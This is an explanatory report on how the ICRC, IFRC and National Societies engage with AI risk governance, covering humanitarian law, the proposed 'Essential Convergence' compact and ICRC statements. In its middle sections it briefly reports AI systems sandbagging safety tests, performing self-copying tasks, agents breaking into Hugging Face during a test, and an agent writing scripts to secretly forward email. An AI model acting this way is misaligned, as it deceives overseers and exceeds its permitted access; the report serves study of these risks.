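# The role of humanitarian organisations and the Red Cross movement in debates on AI risk governance

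## Who are the humanitarian organisations, and what is AI risk governance?

The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement is a worldwide network of humanitarian organisations that began with the care of wounded soldiers in the nineteenth century. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works in armed conflict, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) works mainly in disasters and health emergencies, and National Societies, such as the British Red Cross, each work in their own country. AI risk governance consists of the laws, treaties, institutions and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. The ICRC has pressed for legal limits on war since the 1860s, and armed forces now use AI in war. More recently, scientists have warned that AI could cause harm on the scale of wars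 and disasters, and some humanitarian organisations have begun to take part in that discussion.

### The three parts of the Movement

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a private association under Swiss law. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2017), it has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens, who choose new members themselves, and it is funded mainly by governments and National Societies. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded and shipwrecked troops, prisoners of war and civilians, and according to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission* they bind every state. They give the ICRC the right under international law to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians, bring them relief, and run a central agency that traces missing people. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, also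 requires the ICRC to offer to help warring states find a neutral state to watch over their conduct if they have not agreed on one.

The ICRC also has a mandate to prepare the development of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. In practice, it writes draft texts and submits them to diplomatic conferences, where states decide what to adopt (ICRC, 2017). The Geneva Conventions began as ICRC drafts. It can therefore propose a rule on AI, but only states can adopt it. The ICRC's Statutes also allow it to take any humanitarian initiative that fits its role as a neutral intermediary, and to consider any question that calls for such an institution. This clause probably allows the ICRC to consider dangers from AI outside war, but does not require it to.

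The IFRC has no comparable mandate under the law of war. Its mandate comes from its own constitution and from the Statutes that the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (1986) adopted at an international conference in Geneva. Its tasks include bringing relief to disaster victims, helping National Societies prepare for disasters, and supporting their public health work. It represents the National Societies abroad, and within any country it must act through the National Society or with that society's agreement. On humanitarian law, its role is to assist the ICRC. IFRC officials therefore bring experience of epidemics and floods to discussions of AI, but they have no special authority to interpret the rules on targeting.

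The IFRC's *Guide to the Auxiliary Role* (2021) counts 192 National Societies. Each is "auxiliary" to its country's public authorities, meaning it supports them in humanitarian work while remaining independent. In March 2021, for example, Philippine Red Cross volunteers gave COVID-19 vaccinations (IFRC, *Auxiliary role*). A government agency could have done this work, but doing it did not make the volunteers civil servants. The IFRC describes the societies as private organisations "with a recognised public function". This recognition usually comes through a national law, for which the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) has drafted a model. Such a law typically establishes the society, recognises its auxiliary role and grants it privileges such as tax exemption.

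This arrangement gives a National Society better access to ministries than a campaign group usually has, but it also gives the government a good deal of leverage over the society. Jean Pictet, an ICRC jurist whose earlier book was the source for the Movement's official principles, conceded in *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross* that a substantial number of societies fell far short of those principles. He named maintaining autonomy from the public authorities as one of the difficulties.

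All three parts meet the states that are party to the Geneva Conventions at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, normally every four years. Every delegation has one vote, whether it comes from a state, a National Society, the ICRC or the IFRC. The conference acts through resolutions, which therefore carry the agreement of governments as well as humanitarian workers, unlike a position of the ICRC alone. Within the ICRC, an Assembly made up of its members formulates policy, although commitments by the president or the director-general also bind the organisation. A warning in a speech does not amount to such a commitment. Because the parts of the Movement are independent of one another, an IFRC official who warns about AI does not speak for the ICRC or any National Society.

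### What neutrality forbids

Seven Fundamental Principles, which an International Conference proclaimed in Vienna in 1965, apply to the whole Movement. Humanity is the purpose: to prevent and relieve human suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality governs who receives help. Need alone decides, the most urgent cases come first, and nationality, race, religion, class and political opinion count for nothing. Independence requires each organisation to keep enough autonomy to follow the principles at all times, including a National Society that is subject to its country's laws. (The other three, voluntary service, unity and universality, concern the Movement's own organisation.)

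Neutrality is the principle that matters most for public debate. Under the ICRC's *Our Fundamental Principles*, the Movement may not "take sides in hostilities" or engage in controversies of a political, racial, religious or ideological nature. The stated reason is that an organisation that must cross a front line needs the confidence of the people on both sides.

Pictet gives examples of what neutrality forbids. Medical staff may not tolerate a military observation post on the roof of their hospital. A National Society should refuse to collect money for national defence, and it may not attach itself to a political party, even the governing one, or campaign for ideas that lack an essential connection with the Red Cross mission. Pictet also distinguishes neutrality, which means declining to judge between the parties, from impartiality, which means judging by rules fixed in advance. The ICRC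 is still involved in politics, and Pictet compares it to a swimmer who is up to the neck in water but drowns if he swallows it.

His test of an "essential connection" with the mission helps determine which positions the ICRC can take on AI. The ICRC can ask every state to give up a kind of weapon, because the request applies equally to all of them and concerns the victims of war. It would have a much weaker case for endorsing American restrictions on chip sales to China, or for backing one AI company against its rivals. The test is harder to apply to a call to slow down frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The call's purpose could be purely humanitarian, but governments openly disagree about it, and some would see it as taking sides.

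Neutrality also affects how the ICRC deals with violations of the law. It first raises them with the responsible party in confidence. Its conditions for speaking publicly include that these confidential approaches have failed, that its sources are reliable and verifiable, and that publicity would benefit the people affected.

### Rights groups, campaigners and mediators

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International rely mainly on public pressure. They investigate abuses, publish what they find and name the government or armed group responsible. Their work depends less than the Red Cross's on military permission to visit places such as prisons. Both belong to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013 that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention.

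These groups and the ICRC often ask for similar things at the same meetings. They share an approach known as humanitarian disarmament, which bases the case for limiting a weapon on the harm it does to people rather than on the military balance between states. But the ICRC is not a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and the campaign's demands are not evidence of the ICRC's position.

Private mediators, such as the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, arrange discreet talks between parties to conflicts. Despite its name, the Centre does not distribute relief, and it has no role under the Geneva Conventions. It helps people talk when they cannot easily be seen to meet, and a mediator of this kind can bring AI researchers from rival countries together without asking any government to adopt a position.

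### The rules of war in one example

Suppose an army is buying a new attack drone with software that recognises its targets, and a commander later wants to send it against a power station. The station supplies a barracks, but also a hospital and a town's water pumps.

The first legal question arises years before the attack, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the review covers how the weapon is expected to be used as well as its design. Reviewers might approve the drone for open country and attach conditions to its use in towns. A modification that changes how the weapon functions requires a new review, which matters for weapons that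 depend on software. The state need not foresee every misuse, and Article 36 sets out no procedure for the review. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states that had set one up. Over three-quarters of states are party to the Protocol. The United States is not, though its armed forces review new weapons under their own rules, and the ICRC argues that the duty to review extends to all states.

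Three further rules apply at the time of the attack, and they bind every party to every armed conflict as customary law. Distinction means that the commander may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A power station is normally a civilian object. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) gives the example of a station that supplies a barracks, which can become a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. The commander may not conclude from one such station that the whole national grid is a target.

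If the station passes that test, the commander must assess proportionality by comparing the expected civilian harm with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and may not launch the attack if the harm would be excessive. Civilian harm includes deaths and injuries at the station and foreseeable effects further away, such as a hospital losing electricity or a town losing safe water. The rule allows some civilian harm but gives no formula for weighing the advantage of cutting power to a barracks against the harm of cutting off a town's water. This is one reason the ICRC insists that a human must make the judgement and treat a computer's damage estimate only as information.

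Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. The commander must verify that the station feeds the barracks, look for a way to cut the current without cutting the hospital's supply, give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, and call the drone back if it becomes apparent that the attack would break the other rules. A commander who has no way to recall the drone would struggle to meet this last duty.

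If no treaty mentions a drone of this kind, the Martens clause still applies. The clause is named after a Russian diplomat and dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. In the version in Additional Protocol I, people whom no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A weapon is therefore not lawful merely because no treaty specifically bans it. The International Court of Justice affirmed the clause in its opinion on nuclear weapons, calling it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. How much the clause can achieve alone is less certain. The ICRC holds that a weapon outside the existing rules would violate the clause if the weapon in itself offended against humanity or public conscience. Many lawyers read the clause more narrowly, as a reminder that customary law continues to apply,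 and the Court's opinion did not declare nuclear weapons unlawful in every case.

### Extreme AI risk and the places where states discuss it

The rules in the example apply only in armed conflict, except for the review of weapons, which states must also carry out in peacetime. A company that lost control of an AI model in peacetime would break none of them. Much of what people now fear from AI would also fall outside these rules.

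Extreme AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes very large or irreversible harm. In an interview for Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, said science cannot at present guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Malicious use would include a group using an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Harm that AI causes "on its own" points to loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop what it does. For example, a system might copy itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and go on working there.

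The ICRC also writes about a lack of control, but in a narrower sense. In its account of military AI, this means that the user of a weapon cannot adequately predict or limit its effects. A drone that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier fits that description, even if its owners can ground the whole fleet the next day. The ICRC's concern also covers autonomous weapons that use simple rules and no AI. Its concern about control over weapons therefore does not by itself show that it worries about frontier AI escaping human control, although the two concerns overlap where armed forces adopt the most capable models.

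The forums where governments discuss these matters divide along similar lines. On the civilian side, the AI summits bring together governments and companies and produce declarations and voluntary commitments. They began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the UN body that Bengio co-chairs, has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. It published its first report on 1 July 2026. The panel's work informs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At that meeting, the UN Secretary-General named "red lines" among his four priorities (IISD, 2026).

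Governments discuss military AI in separate forums. The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands started in The Hague in 2023, bring governments, companies and researchers together to agree on voluntary principles. Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons are not binding. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can produce binding protocols, and a Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons under it since 2017. The CCW's member states decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The ICRC wants them to open negotiations on a treaty at their next review conference, which is due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026.

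## What have they said and done about extreme AI risk?

On 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, the IFRC and three other organisations held a separate event in the city to launch *The Essential Convergence* (2026). In it, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes an international compact against the gravest risks of AI. The ICRC did not co-host the event and had no speaker on the programme. In November, after a conference on autonomous weapons, it commented on AI systems acting beyond human control and used those comments to argue for rules on autonomous weapons.

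### The launch in Geneva

The IFRC's partners were the Strategic Foresight Group, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which trains diplomats and military officers, and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on digital technology and conflict. The programme, ICT4Peace's *Launch of The Essential Convergence* (2026), allotted seven minutes to each of four opening addresses. Jagan Chapagain, the IFRC's Secretary General, spoke first, on the "Principle of Protect Humanity for Artificial Intelligence". According to ICT4Peace, he asked the world to base decisions about "technologies that could reshape human safety" on humanitarian values and four of the Movement's principles, with humanity ahead of the other three.

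The next speaker, GCSP director Thomas Greminger (2026), was far more specific about the danger. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, he said that AI "poses existential risks for the future of humanity". He cited scientists' warnings that people may lose control of autonomous AI systems, and spoke of a greater risk of unintentional nuclear war. He also quoted an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from a race for commercial or geopolitical dominance. Greminger told those who thought new agreements impossible in the present political climate that states with very different world views had recently agreed on a convention against cybercrime and a treaty on the oceans. He called the proposed compact "a rather light form of regulation" and said it sounded like common sense to him.

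Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, explained how arms control treaties had come about and how they might inspire a compact on AI. Anda Filip, the head of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, wanted members of parliament to work across borders as well as legislate at home. The programme also listed an address by Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, but ICT4Peace's account of the afternoon does not mention her. A further panel included speakers from India, the African Union, a South African ministry and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. No American or Chinese government official was on the programme, although the compact would achieve little without those two countries.

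### What the compact would do

Sundeep Waslekar, the president of the Strategic Foresight Group, and his team sort extreme risks into four categories. One is offensive cyber capability, meaning AI that finds weaknesses in software and carries out a multi-stage attack by itself. They worry most about AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders, because faster analysis could leave leaders less time to recognise a false alarm. Another category is help with biological and chemical weapons. Their evidence is that people without expertise can use advanced models to produce laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality. Someone with these written instructions still needs materials and practical skill, so the finding suggests a lower barrier to making such weapons but doesn't show that non-experts can make them.

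The remaining categories are manipulation of the public on a very large scale and irreversible loss of control. The team admits that loss of control is the most debated of the four. They cite as early signs that some AI systems have carried out tasks involved in copying themselves and some have deliberately underperformed in safety tests (known as sandbagging).

Waslekar's team uses the history of the atomic bomb to justify acting on risks this uncertain. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) recounts that before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists concluded that the chance was vanishingly small. The team similarly wants AI developers to show, before they proceed, that in their systems "dangerous dynamics decay faster than they propagate". This is roughly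 like an epidemic, which dies out if each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Under such a test, critics would not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. But there is no accepted calculation for an AI model comparable to the physicists' calculation of how quickly a burning atmosphere would lose heat. Depending on how strictly states applied the test, it could rule out every frontier model or none.

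The compact itself would have five parts:

- an international accord that defines unacceptable uses of AI
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks
- an exchange through which countries share reports of incidents
- a multilateral insurance facility, on the theory that insurers would demand rigorous safety standards before covering a high-risk system
- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, under which both the developer and an independent overseer must approve a release

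The accord would name two kinds of AI as unacceptable. The organisers' press note, ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, calls them the two "ultimate dangers". One is AI that would enable someone to make or use weapons of mass destruction, and the other is AI that could permanently escape human control. Both definitions leave questions open. States would have to decide how much help counts as enabling a weapons programme, since even a search engine helps to some extent. Regulators would have to judge from tests whether a system could escape control. If some models underperform on purpose in tests, as the proposal's own evidence suggests, a model that passes before release may still be dangerous, and testers would need ways to detect the deception as well as the dangerous ability.

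Waslekar suggested at the launch that countries agree on a computing threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (simple arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers) to decide which models deserve this scrutiny. The count includes all the operations used to train a model but excludes those used to run it afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, which is just over 10²⁶.

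Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, but computation is a poor guide to danger. Better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and a specialised model of biological data might be hazardous far below the threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group accepts part of this objection. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the centre republished, the group would have states review the threshold as algorithms improve. The article also pairs the threshold with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. The proposed band is also so wide that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would count as high-risk if states chose the bottom of the band but not if they chose the top.

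Waslekar's other practical suggestion was a register of dangerous incidents. Founding Fuel quotes a longer list of what countries would share: near misses, safety failures, newly discovered vulnerabilities and the findings of red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Forbes article adds a possible deadline of about 72 hours and points to aviation, nuclear power and public health, where organisations already report in a similar way. Near misses are probably the most useful entries, since they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but they are also the easiest for a company to leave out, because outsiders might never learn of them.

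The most unusual part of the proposal concerns countries that buy AI. Most existing rules apply to developers, so they depend on the few states where those developers work. Waslekar's team argues that an importing country can set its own conditions for any AI system in its market, through certification, insurance requirements or public purchasing rules. Brazil, for example, might refuse to let its hospitals buy a model without an independent risk assessment, so a developer that wanted to sell to them would have to commission one. A small country that tried this alone might lose access to the product, so the team wants buyers to coordinate. Speakers on the launch panel also discussed using minerals as leverage.

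This could give many governments a say they now lack, but it would work better against some dangers than others. Customers can refuse to buy a badly tested product, but they have no such influence over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a system that its developer has not yet sold. Days after the launch, between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store open-source models, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The test was OpenAI's own, so no purchasing rule in Brasília or Pretoria would have applied to it. The two-key rule would not have helped either, because it governs release.

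### Are the major powers converging?

Waslekar's case for a compact rests on the claim, made in the organisers' press note, that the European Union and seven countries, including the United States, China and Brazil, are "increasingly adopting complementary approaches" to the most severe risks. If that is right, a compact would mostly formalise what states have already accepted separately. The Forbes article sets out much of the evidence, though the measures differ greatly in legal force.

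| Place | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Framework Act and decree, with about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point | Law |
| China | Framework of the standards committee TC260, with a tier for advanced systems near the same level | Technical standards |
| European Union | AI Act, with duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Law |
| United States | Executive order of June 2026, with up to 30 days of government access before release | Voluntary for developers |
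| United States | Great American AI Act, with a comparable computing threshold | Discussion draft |
| California | SB 53, on reporting of critical safety incidents | Law |
| New York | RAISE Act, with notice of incidents within about 72 hours | Law |
| United Arab Emirates | Framework of the company G42, with closer scrutiny as a model's abilities grow | Company policy |

Officials in several political systems have identified much the same hazards, and some have chosen almost the same number, which would make negotiation easier than starting from nothing. But the measures differ in legal force. Korean companies must follow the Framework Act, while American developers can legally decline to take part in the federal scheme. The Emirati entry is one company's policy, and some of the Chinese evidence is similar, since the article also cites a framework that the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia.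 The sources also disagree about legislation. The article describes Brazil and South Korea as passing laws, while the Strategic Foresight Group's own summary describes both countries as still developing them.

The evidence on the United States and China is weaker than the press note's headline suggests. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Such a protocol would restrain third parties without requiring either government to restrain its own developers. At the launch, Greminger said only that the two were "apparently exploring guardrails", mainly against malign actors. A shared fear of terrorists is little evidence that Washington and Beijing would accept limits on systems that might escape their own control.

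It is also somewhat unclear what states are supposed to be converging on. The press note lists two ultimate dangers, while the Forbes article lists four "ultimate risks", adding cyberattacks and mass persuasion. The difference would matter in a negotiation, because the American and Chinese governments could plausibly agree that nobody should use AI to make a pathogen, but a rule on persuasion would draw them into an argument about political speech. According to Founding Fuel, Waslekar's team itself concludes that AI safety governance is becoming "increasingly multipolar" and is not moving towards a single regulatory model. The word "convergence" fits the list of hazards and some of the methods for dealing with them, but not yet the obligations. No government in the table has agreed to let another check whether it keeps its own rules.

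### How far the IFRC committed itself

ICT4Peace wrote that the heads of humanitarian and civil society organisations, including the IFRC, "announced their support" for advancing the report's recommendations. Taken literally, this would mean the IFRC supports a compact with a computing threshold and an incident register. But ICT4Peace was a co-host with an interest in the report's success, and the words it quotes from Chapagain do not endorse the recommendations. He asked for humanitarian principles to guide decisions about powerful technologies, which a government could support while opposing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations or an independent veto over releases.

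Chapagain may have said more in his seven minutes than ICT4Peace quoted, but even a warm endorsement from him would not have been an adopted IFRC position. The IFRC's policies come from its General Assembly, where the National Societies are represented, and from the Governing Board, which acts between the assembly's sessions. Neither the programme nor ICT4Peace's account mentions a decision by either body. The launch therefore shows that the IFRC's most senior official thought the subject important enough to put his organisation's name to the event, but not that the National Societies or the ICRC want a global compact on AI.

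For comparison, the GCSP's director, Greminger, praised the proposal plainly and published his text. Two days later the centre posted *The essential convergence* (2026), a notice of the event with a disclaimer that the views in the report were the authors' own and did not necessarily reflect the centre's. If Greminger's praise did not commit the GCSP, Chapagain's statement of principle can hardly have committed the IFRC.

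The meeting's venue is uncertain. The invitation, GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), directed guests to the IFRC Auditorium, but the notice of 8 July lists the GCSP as the location. The four hosts held the meeting separately from the Global Dialogue, which governments were attending the same day. Delegates to the UN meeting could cross the city to attend, but nothing Chapagain said there became part of the UN's proceedings.

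### The ICRC on AI that acts beyond control

The ICRC had spoken about AI and human control in war well before 2026. In a June 2024 speech in the Asia-Pacific region, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that generative models and other complex AI could make weapons less predictable and speed up military operations "beyond human control". She was describing battles that move too fast for commanders to follow. She did not raise, in that passage, the separate problem of an AI model that resists its developer's attempts to switch it off.

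In September 2025, the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, addressed the Security Council on AI as a matter of international peace and security (*UN Security Council*). The ICRC had by then identified three military applications of AI that pose significant risks: autonomous weapons, decision-making, and information and communication technologies, which include cyber operations. Droege recalled General Omar Bradley's 1948 remark that the world had become one of "nuclear giants and ethical infants", and she feared the same outcome with AI. Although she compared AI with nuclear weapons, her concern was still with how armed forces use it.

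The ICRC used broader language on 21 November 2026, just after states ended their review conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons with a plan for two years of negotiations on autonomous weapons but no commitment that the result would be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and said of AI in general that systems increasingly show the potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the sentence about control in Spanish, and the news site Haberler's Turkish report, *Kızılhaç, ülkelere otonom silahlar için yasal bağlayıcı belge çağrısını yineledi* (2026), gives the same point.

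This goes further than the ICRC's usual concern that a soldier may be unable to predict or limit what a weapon does. The sentence covers developers and testers as well as users, and it applies to AI systems in general, not only those in weapons. It comes close to the UN scientific panel's definition of loss of control, as reported by the Hindustan Times. The mention of testing may well allude to that summer, when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 18 November, three days before the ICRC's statement, OpenAI had disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

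The ICRC drew a narrow conclusion from its broad observation, saying there was no time to lose in setting clear international rules for the development and use of autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish report, the ICRC referred to weapons "with AI and others", which is consistent with its long-standing view that a weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC used the sentence about developers and testers as a reason for urgency in a campaign it had been running for years.

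The July incident supports rules on some weapons better than others. The agents involved were general-purpose systems that could write code and use a network. A sea mine that explodes when a ship passes can do neither, nor can a drone whose software only recognises the outlines of tanks, so escapes from a computer laboratory are weak evidence about whether such weapons will work as intended. The evidence becomes more relevant as armed forces build general-purpose models into their weapons and command systems, because whatever made the models hard to control in the laboratory could also make them hard to control there. The incident would support rules on frontier models at least as directly, since those are the systems that developers and testers have had trouble controlling. In the remarks that the two newspapers reported, the ICRC did not call for such rules, probably because its mandate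 concerns armed conflict.

### The speech to the Security Council

Three days later, on 24 November, the ICRC's president addressed the UN Security Council in a debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. The full title of Spoljaric (2026), *ICRC president*, sums up her demand that "the conduct of hostilities" stay within "the limits of human control", whatever weapons, technology or methods armed forces use. "Technology" could cover a frontier model, but "the conduct of hostilities" limits the demand to war.

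The Egyptian news site El Balad and the Iranian site Javan Online (2026) reported her argument in some detail. She said the world was approaching a point at which people might leave life-and-death decisions in armed conflict entirely to machines. She said AI was already speeding up military operations and widening their scope, with catastrophic consequences for civilians. She also repeated the title of a blog post the ICRC had published a month earlier, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

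Her most striking warning was that it would be very dangerous to wait until these capabilities had become so widespread, entrenched or powerful that nobody could control them effectively. In context, she meant the control that governments exercise through law, though a quick reader could take this as a prediction that AI will escape human control. Once many armies own a weapon and have built their plans around it, they will resist giving it up, even if each weapon obeys its operator perfectly. The power of the technology is one of her three reasons for haste, but the other two, that it could become widespread and entrenched, would apply equally to a cheap and simple drone.

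She also said that human judgement remains necessary for assessing every attack, however accurately a system applies humanitarian law. Her claim does not depend on AI malfunctioning or escaping control, whereas most arguments about extreme AI risk concern systems doing something their makers never wanted.

In both accounts, she said the ICRC was not calling for a halt to all military uses of AI. It wanted states to write clear international rules for developing and using the technology, because without them armies would keep testing it on the battlefield and civilians would suffer from the trial and error. Neither account covers the training of frontier models, their public release or the conduct of the companies that build them. Citing the speech in support of a general pause in AI development would go far beyond what she asked for.

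The press had already blurred this distinction after the Geneva conference. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* gave the impression that machines were about to escape human control, but the remarks by Droege that it took from the Guardian were about the law. She said that if states left autonomous weapons unregulated, it would be "much more difficult to put the genie back in the bottle". She added that the aim was to agree on "red lines that should never be crossed", not to ban every autonomous weapon system. The phrase is easy to misread because scientists and diplomats also speak of red lines for frontier AI, but Droege meant limits set by a weapons treaty.

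The ICRC's position on cyber operations comes closer to the Strategic Foresight Group's agenda. According to *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the ICRC has raised the subject in connection with the Global Mechanism, a standing UN forum on cyber security. It asked states to assess whether existing law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities, or whether those capabilities need further legal limits. An AI agent that can find and exploit a weakness in a hospital's network unaided would concern both organisations, and might well run on a general-purpose model. But the ICRC has asked only for an assessment, which is much less than the treaty it wants on autonomous weapons, and its request concerns the law that applies when such an agent takes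 part in an armed conflict.

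## Why do they engage with extreme AI risk?

At a technology forum in Wuzhen, China, in November 2025, the head of the ICRC's East Asia delegation explained why a humanitarian organisation was talking about AI. Staehelin (2025) said in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI* that AI could help relief work and could also endanger people living amid conflict or other violence. He did not mention frontier models escaping their developers' control. The Movement's reasons for engaging with extreme AI risk come mostly from its statements on nuclear weapons, new weapons in general and cyber attacks, and some of these reasons apply to frontier AI much better than others.

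### Prevention where relief would fail

The best-developed argument goes back to 1945, when Japanese Red Cross and ICRC staff tried to help the dying and wounded in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The ICRC points out in *International humanitarian law and policy* that a nuclear explosion in a city injures an enormous number of people and can destroy the medical services that would treat them. Before a conference in Oslo in 2013, Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, called the challenges of helping survivors "immense", according to Pressenza. The harm also lasts for decades. The *ICRC-IFRC joint statement* (2025) notes that Red Cross hospitals in both cities were still treating survivors for radiation-related illnesses that year.

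In March 2020 the ICRC and the IFRC invited scientists, UN agencies and representatives of about 45 states to review the evidence. Their summary, ICRC and IFRC's *Humanitarian impacts and risks of use of nuclear weapons*, includes a finding from three government conferences in 2013 and 2014. No state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency or the long-term consequences of a detonation in a populated area, and it would probably be impossible to build that capacity even if governments tried. (Coordinated preparation might still help somewhat after the explosion of an improvised device.)

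Helen Durham, then the ICRC's director of law and policy, wrote in *ICRC urgently appeals to states to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used* (2022), "What we cannot prepare for, what we cannot respond to, we must prevent." *Message of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)*, by the ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2024), called for the complete elimination of these weapons. The Movement's own purpose is also at stake. *Price too high* recounts that the impossibility of helping the victims called into question the foundations of both the law of war and Red Cross relief work.

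If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L* without relief, and relief could avert a share *r* of that loss, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). After a flood, *r* can be large, and more boats and clean water raise it further. If *r* is close to zero and nobody can raise it, the only ways to reduce the expected loss are to make the catastrophe less likely or to make it smaller, for example by reducing arsenals.

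At the Geneva launch in July 2026, Greminger linked this way of thinking to AI. He quoted a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he urged prevention "before it is too late". But the case for prevention over relief depends on *r*, which differs greatly among the dangers grouped under extreme AI risk.

Relief organisations could still do a lot in an engineered pandemic. An epidemic spreads over weeks or months, which gives volunteers time to vaccinate people, trace contacts and bury the dead safely. The work is dangerous. The IFRC's *Advocacy and diplomacy* includes a notice mourning a Uganda Red Cross worker who died in the Ebola response in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Durham's premise would hold only for a pathogen that spread faster than vaccines could be produced and also disabled the responders, and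 even then stocks of protective equipment would save some lives. A humanitarian organisation that applied her claim to every AI-assisted pathogen might neglect the preparations it is unusually good at.

The premise that relief workers could not respond fits attacks on infrastructure worst. *New wars, new weapons* (The Strategist, 2019) reports a lecture that year in which Hugo Slim, then the ICRC's head of policy, described staff trucking in water in one place and repairing substations and high-voltage lines in another. Relief workers can therefore help a city without power. A long blackout across a continent would overwhelm them, but engineers could eventually end it. The exception is AI that triggers a false alarm in a nuclear warning system, because the result could be nuclear war, which the ICRC and the IFRC have studied.

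For irreversible loss of control, the premise is true almost by definition, since no response will work if nobody can ever regain control of the system. But the definition doesn't specify what the system would do to people. Relief workers might be able to treat its victims well even if they couldn't stop the system, which would be a job for engineers.

Even where relief would certainly fail, the argument establishes only that somebody must work on prevention, and a relief organisation may not be the best candidate. It has every reason to want safety rules for AI, but technical experts should probably write them. In debates on nuclear weapons, the Movement brought its own testimony from Hiroshima and Nagasaki and a long record in the law of war, but it has no comparable testimony about frontier AI.

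### What field staff see

Cordula Droege made a different argument, based on testimony, to the Security Council in September 2025. She said that over 160 years the ICRC's delegates had seen at first hand what every new weapon did. She contrasted these "actual results" with what developers and users had claimed or hoped for. Promoters of chemical weapons advertised them as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and promoters of blinding lasers called them less lethal than bullets in the 1980s.

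She then addressed the claim that AI will make attacks more precise and help armies obey the law. In today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts, she said, civilians had not fared better, and the ICRC had seen "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation". She concluded that states must not let armies keep developing and using such systems without oversight and regulation, and that states should base this oversight on a realistic assessment of whether the systems are likely to comply with the law.

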